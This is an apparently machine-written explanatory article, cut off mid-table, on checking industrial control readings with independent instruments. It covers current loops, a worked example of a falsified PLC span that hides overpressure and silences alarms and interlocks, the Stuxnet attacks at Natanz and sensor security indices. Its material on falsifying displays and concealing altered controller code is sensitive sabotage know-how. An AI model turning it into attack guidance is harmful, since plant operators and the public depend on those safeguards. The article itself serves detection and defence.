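# Independent Analog Measurement for Industrial Systems Whose Digital Readouts Cannot Be Trusted

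## How a measurement travels from the process to the screen

Independent analog measurement means reading a physical quantity in an industrial plant without going through the computers that control the plant. A dial gauge on a pipe is the simplest example. Such gauges long predate computer control, and plants kept many of them because electronics fail. They are now also useful against tampering, because anyone who controls a plant's computers can make its screens show normal operation while the process is failing, as the Stuxnet malware did with Iran's uranium centrifuges. A gauge that doesn't depend on those computers may then give the only correct reading.

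How much an independent analog gauge adds depends on how the ordinary reading reaches the screen and who can alter it on the way. Engineers call the quantities a plant measures (pressure, level, temperature, speed) process variables. Operational technology (OT) is the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical processes. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the basic arrangement. A sensor measures the process, a controller compares the measurement with a target and commands valves or motors, and a display shows operators the result. The value passes through about ten steps between the pipe and the display, and it can go wrong at nearly all of them.

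### From the pipe to the controller

Suppose a pump pushes water into a pipe. The pipe normally runs at 5 bar (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure), and today the pressure has climbed to 8 bar.

The sensing element is typically a thin diaphragm that bends as the water presses on it. Behind it sits the transmitter, a small instrument that turns the bending into an electrical signal. This one covers 0 to 10 bar. It sends its signal as a direct current along a pair of wires, the current loop, and the usual convention, which the engineering site Control.com sets out in *4 to 20 mA analog current signals*, is that 4 milliamps (mA) stands for 0% of the range and 20 mA for 100%, with everything between in proportion. The professional society for instrument engineers has long had a standard for such signals, ISA's *Compatibility of Analog Signals for Electronic Industrial Process Instruments*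 (1982). For this transmitter:

current = 4 mA + 16 mA × (pressure ÷ 10 bar)

At 8 bar, that gives 4 + 12.8 = 16.8 mA. The signal is analog, meaning the current rises and falls continuously with the pressure. A technician who knows the transmitter's range can put a simple multimeter in the loop, read 16.8 mA and work out by hand that the pressure is 8 bar.

Fend (2020) points out in *Guideline for Analog Sensor Interfaces* that on a 0–20 mA signal, zero pressure and a broken wire both produce no current, so nobody can clearly tell them apart. Starting the signal at 4 mA makes a broken wire easy to recognize, because zero pressure still produces a current.

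The loop ends at an input module in a control cabinet. There, the current passes through a resistor, commonly 250 ohms, which turns 4–20 mA into 1–5 volts, according to Control.com's *Why is 4-20 mA Current Used for Industrial Analog Sensors?* In this example, 16.8 mA becomes 4.2 volts. A converter chip then turns the voltage into a whole number, which is 8,000 on a module that counts from 0 to 10,000 across the range.

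The pressure is now data, stored as a count in the memory of a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors. A count of 8,000 means only "80% of full scale", so the program also needs to know what pressure full scale represents. Engineers have stored a full-scale value of 10 bar, so the controller calculates 0.8 × 10 = 8 bar. This stored relation between a raw signal and a stated value is a calibration. The transmitter has its own calibration, which fixes how much current a given pressure produces, and the two must match.

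### From the controller to the screen

The PLC's program then compares the 8 bar figure with the setpoint, the target value that operators or engineers have entered. The setpoint here is 5 bar, so the program slows the pump. The program may also contain an interlock, which stops or blocks an action when a condition is unsafe. An interlock can be a device or circuit, but in this plant it is a few lines of code that stop the pump at 9 bar.

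Operators see the controllers' values indirectly, through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. The software reads the values from each controller at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and sends them to the operator display. The control center also raises alarms, draws trends and compiles reports, and a database called the historian stores the values.

SCADA software normally reads the controller's memory and has no direct connection to the instrument. If the program that refreshes a memory location stops running, the screen keeps showing the last value written there, as Langner (2013) explains for motor speeds in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, his technical analysis of Stuxnet. When a quantity hardly ever changes, an operator cannot tell from the screen that its value has frozen.

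### One altered number

Suppose someone changes the span stored in the controller from 10 bar to 6.25 bar. The water still presses on the diaphragm at 8 bar, the transmitter still sends 16.8 mA, and the input module still produces 8,000. But the controller now multiplies 0.8 by 6.25 bar, so the screen shows 5 bar, the same reading it shows in normal operation.

| | True span (10 bar) | Rewritten span (6.25 bar) |
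|---|---|---|
| Pressure in the pipe | 8 bar | 8 bar |
| Loop current | 16.8 mA | 16.8 mA |
| Count in the input module | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Value in controller memory | 8 bar | 5 bar |
| Operator display | 8 bar | 5 bar |
| Controller's response | Slows the pump | None |

The controller also acts on the wrong figure. If the pipe starts at a true 5 bar, the loop carries 12 mA, but the altered program computes about 3.1 bar. Because that is below the setpoint of 5 bar, the controller speeds up the pump, as it normally would, until the computed value reaches 5 bar. The true pressure is then 8 bar, and the controller keeps it there.

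Software alarms are unreliable too, because they compare their limits with a number from the same memory. Suppose the high-pressure alarm is set at 7 bar and the interlock at 9 bar. With the rewritten span, the full 20 mA corresponds to only 6.25 bar, so the computed pressure would not reach the alarm limit until the current was 21.9 mA, which is beyond the top of the signal range. The interlock would need 27 mA. Neither can act, although both are still in the program, unchanged.

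The historian stores 5 bar with a correct time stamp. An engineer who pulls the trend a month later finds 5 bar in the record, 5 bar in the shift report and an empty alarm log. All three depend on the same number, though they look like separate pieces of evidence. If the historian also stored the raw count, the record would at least include the 8,000, but an intruder who can write to the controller may be able to falsify that too.

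Intruders can also disable alarms. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with CISA, the NSA and other US agencies, describes intrusions into internet-connected PLCs at municipal, water and energy organizations. The intruders altered data on operator and SCADA displays. They also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without alerting operators. At one victim, the altered program kept the ordinary control functions but added logic that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by the security research group Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, traces one group's progression from defacing operator displays, which anyone in the room would notice, to manipulating safety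 controls.

### Who can change the value

Many people can change a reading in the course of ordinary work, and most of them should be able to, because transmitters need recalibrating and wrong spans need correcting. At each step between the process and the screen, it matters who has the access to change the reading.

| Step | What someone can change there | Who normally has access |
|---|---|---|
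| Sensing element | The pressure that reaches it, for instance by closing the small valve that connects it to the pipe | Instrument technicians, anyone on the plant floor |
| Transmitter | Range and zero point | Technicians on site; engineers using device-management software |
| Current loop | Wiring and terminals | Electricians, technicians |
| Input module | Signal type and settings | Control engineers |
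| Controller memory and logic | Span, setpoints, alarm limits, interlock logic | Control engineers, outside integrators, vendors; operators for setpoints |
| Network | Values in transit | Network administrators |
| SCADA and operator display | Scaling, graphics, alarm settings | SCADA engineers, system administrators |
| Historian | Stored records | Database administrators, sometimes business staff |

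Engineers often sort this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, places sensors at level 0, PLCs at level 1, SCADA and operator displays at level 2, and historians at level 3, with the company's business networks above. NIST's list of weaknesses gives reasons to doubt that the instruments at the bottom are out of an intruder's reach. Many modern transmitters accept settings over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. Many asset management systems, which plants buy to monitor the health of their instruments, can also reconfigure them. Vendors and integrators log in remotely to do maintenance. Many OT protocols also have no authentication, so someone already on the network may be able to alter a value between the controller and the screen.

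The right-hand column of the table describes normal access, but an intruder who takes over an engineer's tools gets the engineer's access. In the 2026 intrusions, the attackers connected to exposed PLCs with the manufacturers' programming software. The FBI and its partners recommend turning the physical mode switch on Rockwell Automation controllers to "run," which blocks program changes over the network, so that someone must be at the cabinet to make them.

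### Loss of view, manipulation of view and honest faults

Security specialists distinguish loss of view, in which operators know they can no longer see process values, from manipulation of view, in which the values they see look valid but are false. Both terms come from ATT&CK, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of View* (2020, since updated) lists several recent cases. In Poland in December 2025, attackers wiped and damaged equipment at energy facilities and cut the grid operators' view of them. In the United States in 2026, someone changed the passwords on internet-facing controllers, and water utilities could no longer monitor equipment such as water towers and pumping stations. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports boil-water notices and a switch to manual operation. These events are serious,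 but operators who see a blank screen at least know to send someone to look.

A false reading gives operators no cue to respond. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Manipulation of View* (2020), the process can be in a very different state from the one reported, and operators acting on the report may issue the commands that cause the damage. In the pipe example, an operator who wanted a little more pressure would raise the setpoint, believing it was safe. Manipulation of view is not always easy to separate from loss of view. MITRE files the altered displays of the 2026 Iranian campaign under loss of view, although false data on a working screen better fits the definition of manipulation of view.

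Accidental sensor faults are much more common than attacks. Diaphragms drift, connecting tubes clog, and wires corrode. A broken wire is easy to detect because the current drops to near zero, but a drifting transmitter produces plausible wrong values and can mislead a control room for weeks. People also make mistakes. NIST gives the example of an operator who types 100 instead of 10 as a setpoint. The false 5 bar reading could also be accidental. If a technician replaces a 0–6.25 bar transmitter with a 0–10 bar model and nobody updates the controller's scaling, the screen shows 5 bar when the true pressure is 8 bar, just as it does after an attack.

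A fault and an attack can produce the same wrong reading, but they differ in how they affect the plant's other readings. A drifting transmitter does not affect the one next to it, so a second instrument on the same pipe will usually expose the fault. Redundant equipment handles this kind of failure well. But an intruder who controls the PLC can falsify both readings so that they agree. NIST therefore warns that the redundancy built into SCADA systems may not be enough against a malicious attack.

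### Out-of-band measurement

For manipulation of view, MITRE recommends using an out-of-band channel to check the data from the main one. A measurement is out-of-band if it reaches its reader without passing through anything the suspected party can alter. Nobody can say whether a given instrument qualifies until someone specifies who the suspected party is.

If an outside attacker has broken into the SCADA server but got no further, a small panel on the front of the PLC that shows the value in controller memory is out-of-band with respect to that attacker. If the attacker has reached the PLC, the panel is worthless as a check, and the multimeter in the current loop is the useful instrument. The same is true if the control software is suspect, whether for an accidental or a deliberate fault, because the panel shows whatever that software computes.

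Tampering is harder to detect when a vendor maintains the device-management software and can reset the transmitter's range remotely. Suppose someone changes that range from 0–10 bar to 0–16 bar. At 8 bar, the transmitter now sends 12 mA, half of full scale. The controller, still correctly set to 0–10 bar, computes 5 bar. A technician who suspects the controller puts a multimeter in the loop, reads 12 mA, and uses the 0–10 bar label on the instrument to convert it. The technician also gets 5 bar, because the analog loop current itself is wrong.

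"Analog" and "out-of-band" are different properties. Analog describes the form of a signal, while out-of-band describes the path it takes and who can reach that path. A needle on a control-room panel is analog, but if the PLC drives the needle, it shows whatever value the PLC puts out. A battery-powered logger with its own sensor and a mobile connection to the shift manager's phone is entirely digital, yet it can be out-of-band with respect to everyone who works on the plant's control system. For operators who lose their view of the process, MITRE also suggests a digital option, a separate channel built on different technology, such as a 3G or 4G wireless link. If the suspect is the company that makes the logger, though, the needle might be more trustworthy.

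## Why the operators at Natanz saw normal readings

The best-known case of manipulation of view is Stuxnet, malware that spread through Windows computers to the Siemens PLCs at Iran's uranium enrichment plant near Natanz. It was designed to damage centrifuges without the staff finding out why. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) attributes it to the United States and Israel, citing anonymous officials.

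Stuxnet contained two attacks, from different years and on different controllers. The attack that replayed a looped recording of sensor signals did not change the centrifuges' speed. Popular accounts usually merge the two into a single attack, in which the malware spun the centrifuges too fast while it played the control room a recording of normal operation.

The plant's control systems had no internet connection. Langner thinks contractors carried the malware in on laptops and USB sticks. The security company Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to five organizations, all with a presence in Iran (*W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, 2011).

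### A plant that tolerated broken machines

A gas centrifuge spins a thin cylinder, called the rotor, about a thousand times a second. Uranium hexafluoride gas flows in, the heavier uranium drifts towards the wall, and the gas leaves in two streams, one slightly enriched and one slightly depleted. Because a single centrifuge enriches the gas so little, Iran piped 164 of them together into a cascade of 15 stages. Fresh gas entered at stage 10, and the enriched and depleted gas moved towards opposite ends. Eighteen cascades made up a unit of 2,952 machines.

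Iran's IR-1 centrifuge is based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole and passed on. Spinning the rotor too fast or letting the gas pressure inside it rise too high can overload the rotor wall and break it. The rotor also vibrates at certain critical speeds. The IR-1 runs above these speeds, so it has to pass through them whenever it starts or stops, and it can break each time.

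According to Langner, Iran never got the IR-1 centrifuge to run reliably. It made centrifuges faster than they broke, and built a Cascade Protection System to keep production going when they failed. Every centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast shut-off valves. When a machine began to shake, the valves cut it off from the piping, a green dot on the control-room screen turned grey, and technicians replaced the machine while the rest of the cascade kept running.

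But cutting off several machines in one stage raised the gas pressure in the others, so Iran gave each stage an exhaust valve with a pressure sensor and a small dedicated pressure controller. If the pressure rose above a threshold, the controller opened the valve and released gas into a dump system.

The attacks targeted two models of Siemens PLC. The overpressure attack targeted the large S7-417, which handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades. The rotor-speed attack targeted the smaller S7-315, which handled the frequency converters, the power supplies that set the speed of the centrifuge motors.

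### The overpressure attack

The early version of Stuxnet ran inside the S7-417 controller, between the electrical inputs and the plant's own program. Most of the time it passed the sensor signals through unchanged. Before an attack it recorded 21 seconds of them, and during the attack it fed that recording to the plant's program in a loop. The program kept running as usual, but everything it sent to the operators' screens and the software alarms was calculated from the recording.

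| During the overpressure attack | What the screens showed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Gas pressure in the stages | The last normal values, repeated | Rising, possibly to five times normal |
| Centrifuges cut off from the piping | The few that were off beforehand | About 110 of 164 in each cascade under attack |
| Valve commands from the program or the operators | Issued as usual | No effect |

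*Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 Symantec analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, found that the code allowed about two hours for the pressure to build up. A 21-second loop would repeat about 350 times in that time. A statistical test can detect exact repetition, but a person watching the screen would probably have seen only the usual slight fluctuations in pressure. An operator who tried to move a valve might have noticed that nothing responded, because, according to Symantec's short summary of the attack, the code blocked any change to the valves during the attack.

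With most of the machines shut off, gas kept flowing into the cascade but had little or no way out. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) gives a rough calculation of the effect. The gas pressure at the rotor wall is normally about 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure is 760). A fivefold increase would raise it to 100 to 150 torr, and at room temperature the gas turns solid at about 130. Solid uranium hexafluoride building up unevenly on a spinning rotor would throw it off balance. The calculation puts the possible loss at up to 30 centrifuges per cascade if the machines in the feed stage survived.

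The exhaust valves were meant to prevent this build-up, and the looped recording alone would not have disabled them, because each valve had its own pressure controller with its own sensor. Langner suggests, though he marks this as uncertain, that the attackers changed the calibration stored in the pressure controllers so that they read any sensor signal as normal pressure. This would be the same falsification as the rewritten span in the 8 bar pipe, but in a device one step closer to the process. A data link connected the pressure controllers to the S7-417, which the attackers already controlled, so the controllers were not the separate layer of protection that an engineer looking at the plant might well have taken them for.

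### The rotor-speed attack

The version that security companies discovered in 2010 dates from 2009 and attacked the motors. Symantec gives the speed settings in hertz, or revolutions per second. The code first ordered 1,410 Hz (84,600 revolutions per minute, or rpm) in a 15-minute run. About a month later, it ordered 2 Hz (120 rpm) and then a return to 1,064 Hz (63,840 rpm) in a 50-minute run. After another month, it ordered the high speed again. Langner gives the normal speed as 63,000 rpm, the figure in Khan's 2004 confession.

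These are all commanded speeds, and heavy rotors take time to reach them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated how far the rotors' speed could have changed. The code had the drives speed up by 0.3525 Hz per second, or about 317 Hz in 15 minutes. A rotor starting at 1,064 Hz would have reached 1,381 Hz. Iran often ran its machines at only 1,007 Hz to protect them, and a rotor starting at that speed would have reached 1,324 Hz. The rotor's aluminum fails at roughly 1,400 to 1,432 Hz, so it might just have held, although the rotor could also have broken at another resonance on the way up. In the slow run, the speed may have dropped by less than 200 Hz before the time was up. The rotors may therefore never have come near the familiar figure of 120 rpm, which is the speed the attackers commanded.

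This attack produced the false reading much more crudely than the overpressure attack did. While the code was changing the speeds, it suspended the plant's own program on the S7-315, so the speeds in the controller's memory froze at their last normal values. Langner found no replay of sensor signals in this code.

Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so a frozen reading looked normal. Gas pressure fluctuates continually, so operators would have been more likely to notice a frozen reading, which is probably why the attackers used a recording for the S7-417.

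It isn't certain that anyone at Natanz could see rotor speed on a screen. The code was built to work with WinCC, a display program from Siemens. Langner found no WinCC screen in published footage of the control rooms, though he thinks there may have been panels elsewhere, for instance in the cascade hall. For this attack, then, "the operators saw normal readings" means that any display that got its data from the infected controller would have shown a normal speed.

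Other information remained correct. The attackers did not disable the Cascade Protection System during the speed changes, so it would have kept isolating cracked centrifuges and turning their dots grey. *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* (Albright and Stricker, 2010) reports that the malware switched off the warnings in the drive controls, but that Symantec had found no code to stop the plant from emptying gas from its centrifuges. The staff would have seen centrifuges breaking while every available speed reading was normal, and most engineers in that position would look for the fault in the centrifuges.

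### Where Langner and Symantec disagree

The account that merges the two attacks comes from respectable sources. The officials who spoke to Sanger described code that recorded normal operation for weeks and then, when it attacked, sent the control room signals that all was well. Warrick wrote in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*, a Washington Post report from early 2011, that the centrifuges spun too fast while false signals reassured the operators, and he credited the finding to Symantec. Langner calls the merged account the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet, though he concedes that he and his colleagues uncovered the replay in 2010 and that he emphasized it in a TED talk.

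Symantec's dossier appears to contradict Langner on this point, stating that Stuxnet recorded the drives' normal frequencies and played them back to WinCC during the sabotage. The two analyses may describe different parts of the system. Langner is writing about the code on the controller, while the dossier places the playback in a file that Stuxnet replaced on the Windows computers that communicate with the controller. According to both, the plant's own program stopped running. The dossier gives the playback only a few sentences, whereas Langner explains how the stale values arise and adds that the S7-417 loop would not even work on the smaller PLC. His account of the controller is better supported, but it leaves open whether some playback also took place on the Windows computers. Someone choosing a second instrument doesn't need to settle the question, because in both accounts every speed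 reading that passes through the controller and the infected computers is worthless during the attack.

Symantec and Langner also disagreed about whether the overpressure code worked. In its 2011 dossier, Symantec judged the code unfinished because a piece was missing, and concluded that it never ran. Langner replied in a blog post that this was implausible. He had found only a few errors in some 12,000 lines, which seemed normal to him for a program of that size. Two years later, McDonald and colleagues published their analysis of the 2007 version, which contained the missing piece and a complete attack. Both sides had been partly right, since the attack was finished in the early version but the later version carried it without running it, as Langner himself wrote in 2013.

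The accounts still differ. McDonald and colleagues describe the code opening nearly all of a set of auxiliary valves for a few minutes near the end of the attack. The Institute for Science and International Security suspects that most of these are exhaust valves, in which case opening them would have emptied the cascade. In Langner's account, the exhaust valves stay shut throughout because the pressure controllers have been de-calibrated. McDonald and colleagues don't mention any de-calibration.

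The analysts also disagree about the attackers' aims. McDonald and colleagues stress that the code provided for five times the normal pressure, enough to do serious damage and perhaps to solidify the gas. Langner thinks the attackers took great care to avoid such damage, since wrecking hundreds of centrifuges at once would have exposed them. He believes they wanted to strain the rotors so that they would break prematurely, but not right away. The fivefold pressure is one of several conditions that make the code go on to open the valves, and it doesn't settle the disagreement because it could have been either a target or an upper limit.

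### What happened to the centrifuges

The code shows what the attackers meant to do, but not what happened in the plant. Nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. Before it acts, the rotor-speed code checks for frequency converters from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used converters from these manufacturers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, didn't know which converters the plant had either.

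The figure that most accounts quote, about 1,000 destroyed centrifuges, comes from inspection data. IAEA inspectors regularly recorded how many cascades were enriching uranium, how many were under vacuum (usually spinning, but without gas) and how many had lost machines. Albright and colleagues compiled these counts, and the trouble is plainest in one unit, A26:

| Unit A26 (18 cascades) | Enriching | Under vacuum | With centrifuges disconnected |
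|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The IAEA's February 2010 report states only that "a number of" centrifuges had been disconnected in eleven cascades, which together hold 1,804. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran took out and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, and inferred that these had broken. Two European diplomats with access to the agency's files gave Warrick a similar figure, 900 to 1,000. Inspectors could count the machines leaving the building but could not tell from examining them why they had failed. Iran told the agency that the machines had stood idle for months and needed refurbishing.

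The table also shows that A26 was in trouble before anyone disconnected anything, because the number of cascades enriching uranium had already halved between June and November 2009. That drop is consistent with either a rotor-speed attack that began in the summer or a bad batch of components. Albright and colleagues considered the bad batch but found it hard to see why the fault would take so long to appear. They concluded only that Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation. Iran's statements don't settle the question. In November 2010 the head of the country's atomic energy organization said that his staff had caught the virus before it could do harm, but days later President Ahmadinejad said that software had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges.

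Sanger dates the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges to the weeks after Stuxnet became public in the summer of 2010. By then the disconnections in A26 were at least five months old. His sources may have meant another episode or confused separate events. The inspectors' counts are better evidence of the date than officials' memories. The article also repeats a story that the worm escaped from Natanz when an engineer connected a computer to the centrifuges. Langner considers that technically impossible because an infected controller held only the attack code, which could not infect a computer.

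The evidence for the overpressure attack is even thinner. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that up to 20% of the centrifuges crashed in the plant's first phase of operation, close to the figure of about 18% per cascade that its calculation allows for. It also found that for much of 2007 the plant used more uranium per kilogram of product than it should have, possibly because gas was ending up in the dump system. The institute itself says that incompetent operation would explain both findings.

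### Why sabotage looked like poor reliability

Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that as many as 10% of the IR-1 centrifuges could fail in a year. At its peak in November 2009, the plant had 8,692 of them installed. If 10% of those failed in a year, Natanz would have lost more than two centrifuges a day without any sabotage, and each cascade about one every three weeks. A few extra failures after a monthly attack would have been very hard to notice. Even 1,000 removals in six months, the period Warrick gives, is only a little more than twice the 10% annual rate.

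For the first couple of years, according to Sanger (2012) in *Obama's 'Secret Wars' Against America's Threats*, the Iranians knew only that their centrifuges were failing. One of the attackers told Sanger they expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. This seems to have worked, since Sanger's sources also heard that people at the plant lost their jobs. Langner estimates that well over half the cost of developing Stuxnet went into hiding it.

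Stuxnet also hid its changes from the engineers' own tools. An engineer who suspected the controller would normally connect a computer and read out the controller's program. Symantec found that if Stuxnet had infected that computer, it returned a clean copy of the altered parts and left its own additions out of the program listing.

The protection system made things worse by making broken centrifuges seem routine, which its designers can't have intended. Langner compares Natanz with an early cascade at Urenco, the European enrichment company whose design Iran was using second-hand. That cascade had no shut-off valves and very little instrumentation, because its centrifuges ran reliably. In a plant like that, a broken rotor is unusual and someone has to explain it. At Natanz, it appeared as a grey dot and the maintenance crew dealt with it. Grey dots are visible in official press photographs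 of Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit.

### What would have shown the truth

A pressure gauge on the stage piping, with its own sensor and calibration, would have exposed the overpressure attack if someone had read it during the roughly two hours that mattered. It would have had to be a vacuum gauge, because the cascades run at close to vacuum and even five times their normal pressure is far below atmospheric pressure.

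The pressure readings already available on the plant floor might not have helped. Langner identified the pressure controllers in the footage as a commercial model with a front panel that displays the pressure and the setpoint. If he is right that the attackers changed the calibration in these controllers, the panel would have displayed the falsified pressure. In his account, the sensors' analog output still followed the real pressure, and the reading became false only when the controller interpreted that output. A technician could have worked out the true pressure by measuring a sensor's output with a voltmeter and converting it using a paper copy of the sensor's calibration.

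The obvious instrument for detecting the rotor-speed attack is a frequency meter on the cable between the converter and the motor. It would have measured the current that drove the centrifuge, and nothing in the S7-315 could have altered the result. During the fast run, the reading would have risen by some 300 Hz while the value in the controller's memory did not change. The meter would have shown nothing unusual during the overpressure attack, which didn't change the speed, so the plant would have needed a second instrument to detect that. A meter that kept a record would have been much better than one that somebody had to look at, since the rotor-speed attack took up less than an hour a month.

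Staff might also have heard the speed changes. Langner points out that experienced people in the cascade hall would notice 164 centrifuges slowing almost to a stop and speeding up again, if they took off their ear protection. Where WinCC was in use, the malware synchronized up to six cascades, which would have made the change more obvious. Albright and colleagues estimate that the rotors may have slowed by less than 200 Hz, which weakens this argument a little. The fast run should have been audible too. If the pitch of the hum follows rotor speed, going from 1,064 to 1,381 Hz raises it by more than four semitones, though a rise spread over 15 minutes is easier to miss than a sudden one.

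Some digital checks would also have worked. A clean engineering computer would have found the foreign code on the controllers. Infected WinCC systems also queried the controllers every five seconds for data that should not have been there, and Langner noticed this traffic in his laboratory within hours. But these checks require someone to suspect the control system first, and a pressure gauge or a frequency meter could have given them a reason to suspect it.

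The IAEA had measurements that didn't depend on the plant's controllers. To make sure that Iran wasn't diverting nuclear material, it kept cameras on every entrance to the plant, and its inspectors later examined each item that had gone in or out. Warrick describes how the cameras recorded crate after crate of broken equipment leaving. The footage, which Stuxnet did not affect, gave outsiders good evidence that something had gone wrong and a rough idea of how much, but it couldn't show them the cause. The plant's managers learned even less from the count, because they already knew how many machines they were replacing.

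The agency also checked the uranium itself. In October 2010, its inspectors verified that the plant had taken in 34,737 kg of uranium hexafluoride since February 2007 and yielded 3,135 kg of enriched product, according to the IAEA's November report. That is about 11 to 1, where the Institute for Science and International Security would expect about 10 to 1. So the plant had been somewhat wasteful, but a total over more than three years can't reveal an attack that lasts two hours. Output was no better as a warning, since Iran replaced its broken machines quickly and production of enriched uranium rose in the quarter when A26 lost its centrifuges.

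Sanger writes that the Iranians eventually distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. The claim is plausible but poorly sourced. He presents it as word that "circulated" through the IAEA, and gives no date or named witness. Neither Warrick nor Albright and colleagues mention it, though they also had contacts close to the agency. Sanger also doesn't say what these people were looking at, which affects whether they could have detected the attacks. An observer could have caught the rotor-speed attack by listening to the rotors, but reading the front panel of a de-calibrated pressure controller would have given the same normal pressure that the control room already had.

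## What makes one measurement independent of another

Two measurements of the same quantity are independent if nothing can make both of them wrong in the same way. No two instruments in a real plant fully meet that standard, because they measure the same process and usually the same people maintain them. In practice, a second gauge's independence depends on what it shares with the first and who could use a shared part to falsify both.

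### Listing what each reading depends on

The simplest test is to list everything each reading depends on, from the pipe to the person who reads it, and compare the lists. Suppose the plant with the 5 bar water pipe adds a second pressure transmitter with its own meter on the pump-room wall, so that staff can check the control room's figure.

| The reading depends on | Control-room reading | Pump-room reading | Shared? |
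|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping point (where the instrument connects to the pipe) | Small valve on the pipe | Branch off the same valve | Yes |
| Sensor | Transmitter A | Transmitter B, same model | Design only |
| Calibration | Range stored in A | Range stored in B | No |
| Power | Supply in the control cabinet | Same supply | Yes |
| Configuration tool | Device-management software | Same software | Yes |
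| Maintainer | Instrument contractor | Same contractor | Yes |
| Display | Operator display, fed by the PLC | Meter on the wall | No |
| Reader | Control-room operator | Technician on rounds | No |

The two instruments share four things on the list, and some matter more than others. The instruments look separate on a drawing because each has its own cables and display.

The shared power supply is mostly harmless if it fails completely, because both readings disappear and everyone notices. A weak supply is worse because it may not provide the voltage a transmitter needs to drive a large current around its loop. Both readings could then be right at 5 bar and too low at 9 bar.

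The shared tapping point is a more serious weakness. If its small valve closes or its tube clogs, both transmitters keep measuring the water trapped behind the blockage, and both may show 5 bar indefinitely. If the plant is worried about intruders, the device-management software is a greater weakness still, because anyone who controls it can reset both ranges remotely. The contractor authorized to service the transmitters can also reset both by hand, or accidentally miscalibrate both by checking them against the same faulty reference gauge.

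### Chance failures and deliberate ones

When failures are random, independence is a matter of probability. If two readings are each badly wrong 1% of the time and the causes are unrelated, both are wrong at once 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000 checks. If one failure in ten instead comes from a shared cause, such as the clogged tube, both are wrong about 0.11% of the time, roughly eleven times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it's why adding a third or fourth identical gauge soon stops helping.

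These figures are no use against an adversary, who can cause both faults deliberately. The relevant number is the fewest separate compromises needed to make every reading agree on a false value. An analyst can find it by listing, for each reading, the things that would let someone falsify it, then looking for the smallest set of compromises that includes at least one entry from every list. In the example, the device-management software is on both lists, so the number is one. If the plant gives transmitter B its own tapping point and physically locks its settings against remote changes, an intruder needs two compromises, but the contractor, who has legitimate access to both instruments, still needs only one.

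Control theorists have a formal version of this count, the security index. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg, 2025) traces it to 2010 work on power grids, where it meant the smallest number of sensors an attacker must falsify to stay undetected. *Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks* (Chong and Kuijper, 2016) connects it with error-correcting codes, which let a receiver find and repair damaged data. It defines the index, δ, as the smallest number of sensors whose readings change in any possible movement of the system. If an attacker falsifies fewer than δ sensors, the readings contradict each other and the attack is detectable, and if the number is below δ/2, the operators can also work out the true values.

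For three pressure gauges on one pipe, δ is 3. If one gauge is false, it disagrees with the other two, and the staff can tell which one to ignore. If two are false and agree with each other, the third still contradicts them, but anyone who goes with the majority will choose the wrong value. With only two gauges, one false reading shows that something is wrong, but the staff have to guess which gauge to believe. Adding sensors of another kind may not raise δ. For example, a plant with ten thermometers and one pressure gauge has a δ of 1 if its pressure can change without affecting the temperature.

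*Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (2018) extends the count to actuators, the valves, pumps and motors that act on the process. An attack is perfectly undetectable if every reading is exactly what it would have been without the attack. As Shinohara and colleagues restate the index, an actuator with a value of 1 is the most vulnerable, because an attacker can misuse it undetected without tampering with any other component. If the attacker cannot tamper with some of the sensors, the index can be infinite, meaning that no combination of the remaining components can hide the attack.

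There is a good mathematical argument for a single protected gauge, but one gauge can miss an attack that controls more than one device. On a pipe with one pump, a protected pressure gauge will show any misuse of the pump that changes the pressure. If an attacker also controls a valve downstream, they could run the pump harder and open the valve to keep the pressure at the gauge at 5 bar. Far more water than usual would then go through the pipe, and only a protected flow meter would show it.

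The formal results rest on simplified, linear models of a plant, and Chong and Kuijper leave out measurement noise. Real gauges always disagree a little, so an attacker can hide a small falsification within the normal tolerance. The index also counts each sensor as a separate task for the attacker, which is often wrong. Langner notes that the method he thinks Stuxnet used to de-calibrate the pressure sensors at Natanz would have worked on six more sensors on the cascade's feed and outlet lines, because they used the same products and logic. After solving the problem for one sensor, the attackers would have needed little extra effort for the others.

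### Six second instruments

Each instrument in the table below is a plausible check on the control room's pressure reading, but each shares something with that reading.

| Second instrument | What it shares | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel meter on the same current loop | Tapping point, sensor, transmitter range, loop power | False values in the PLC, network or operator display | A changed transmitter range, a drifting sensor, a blocked tube |
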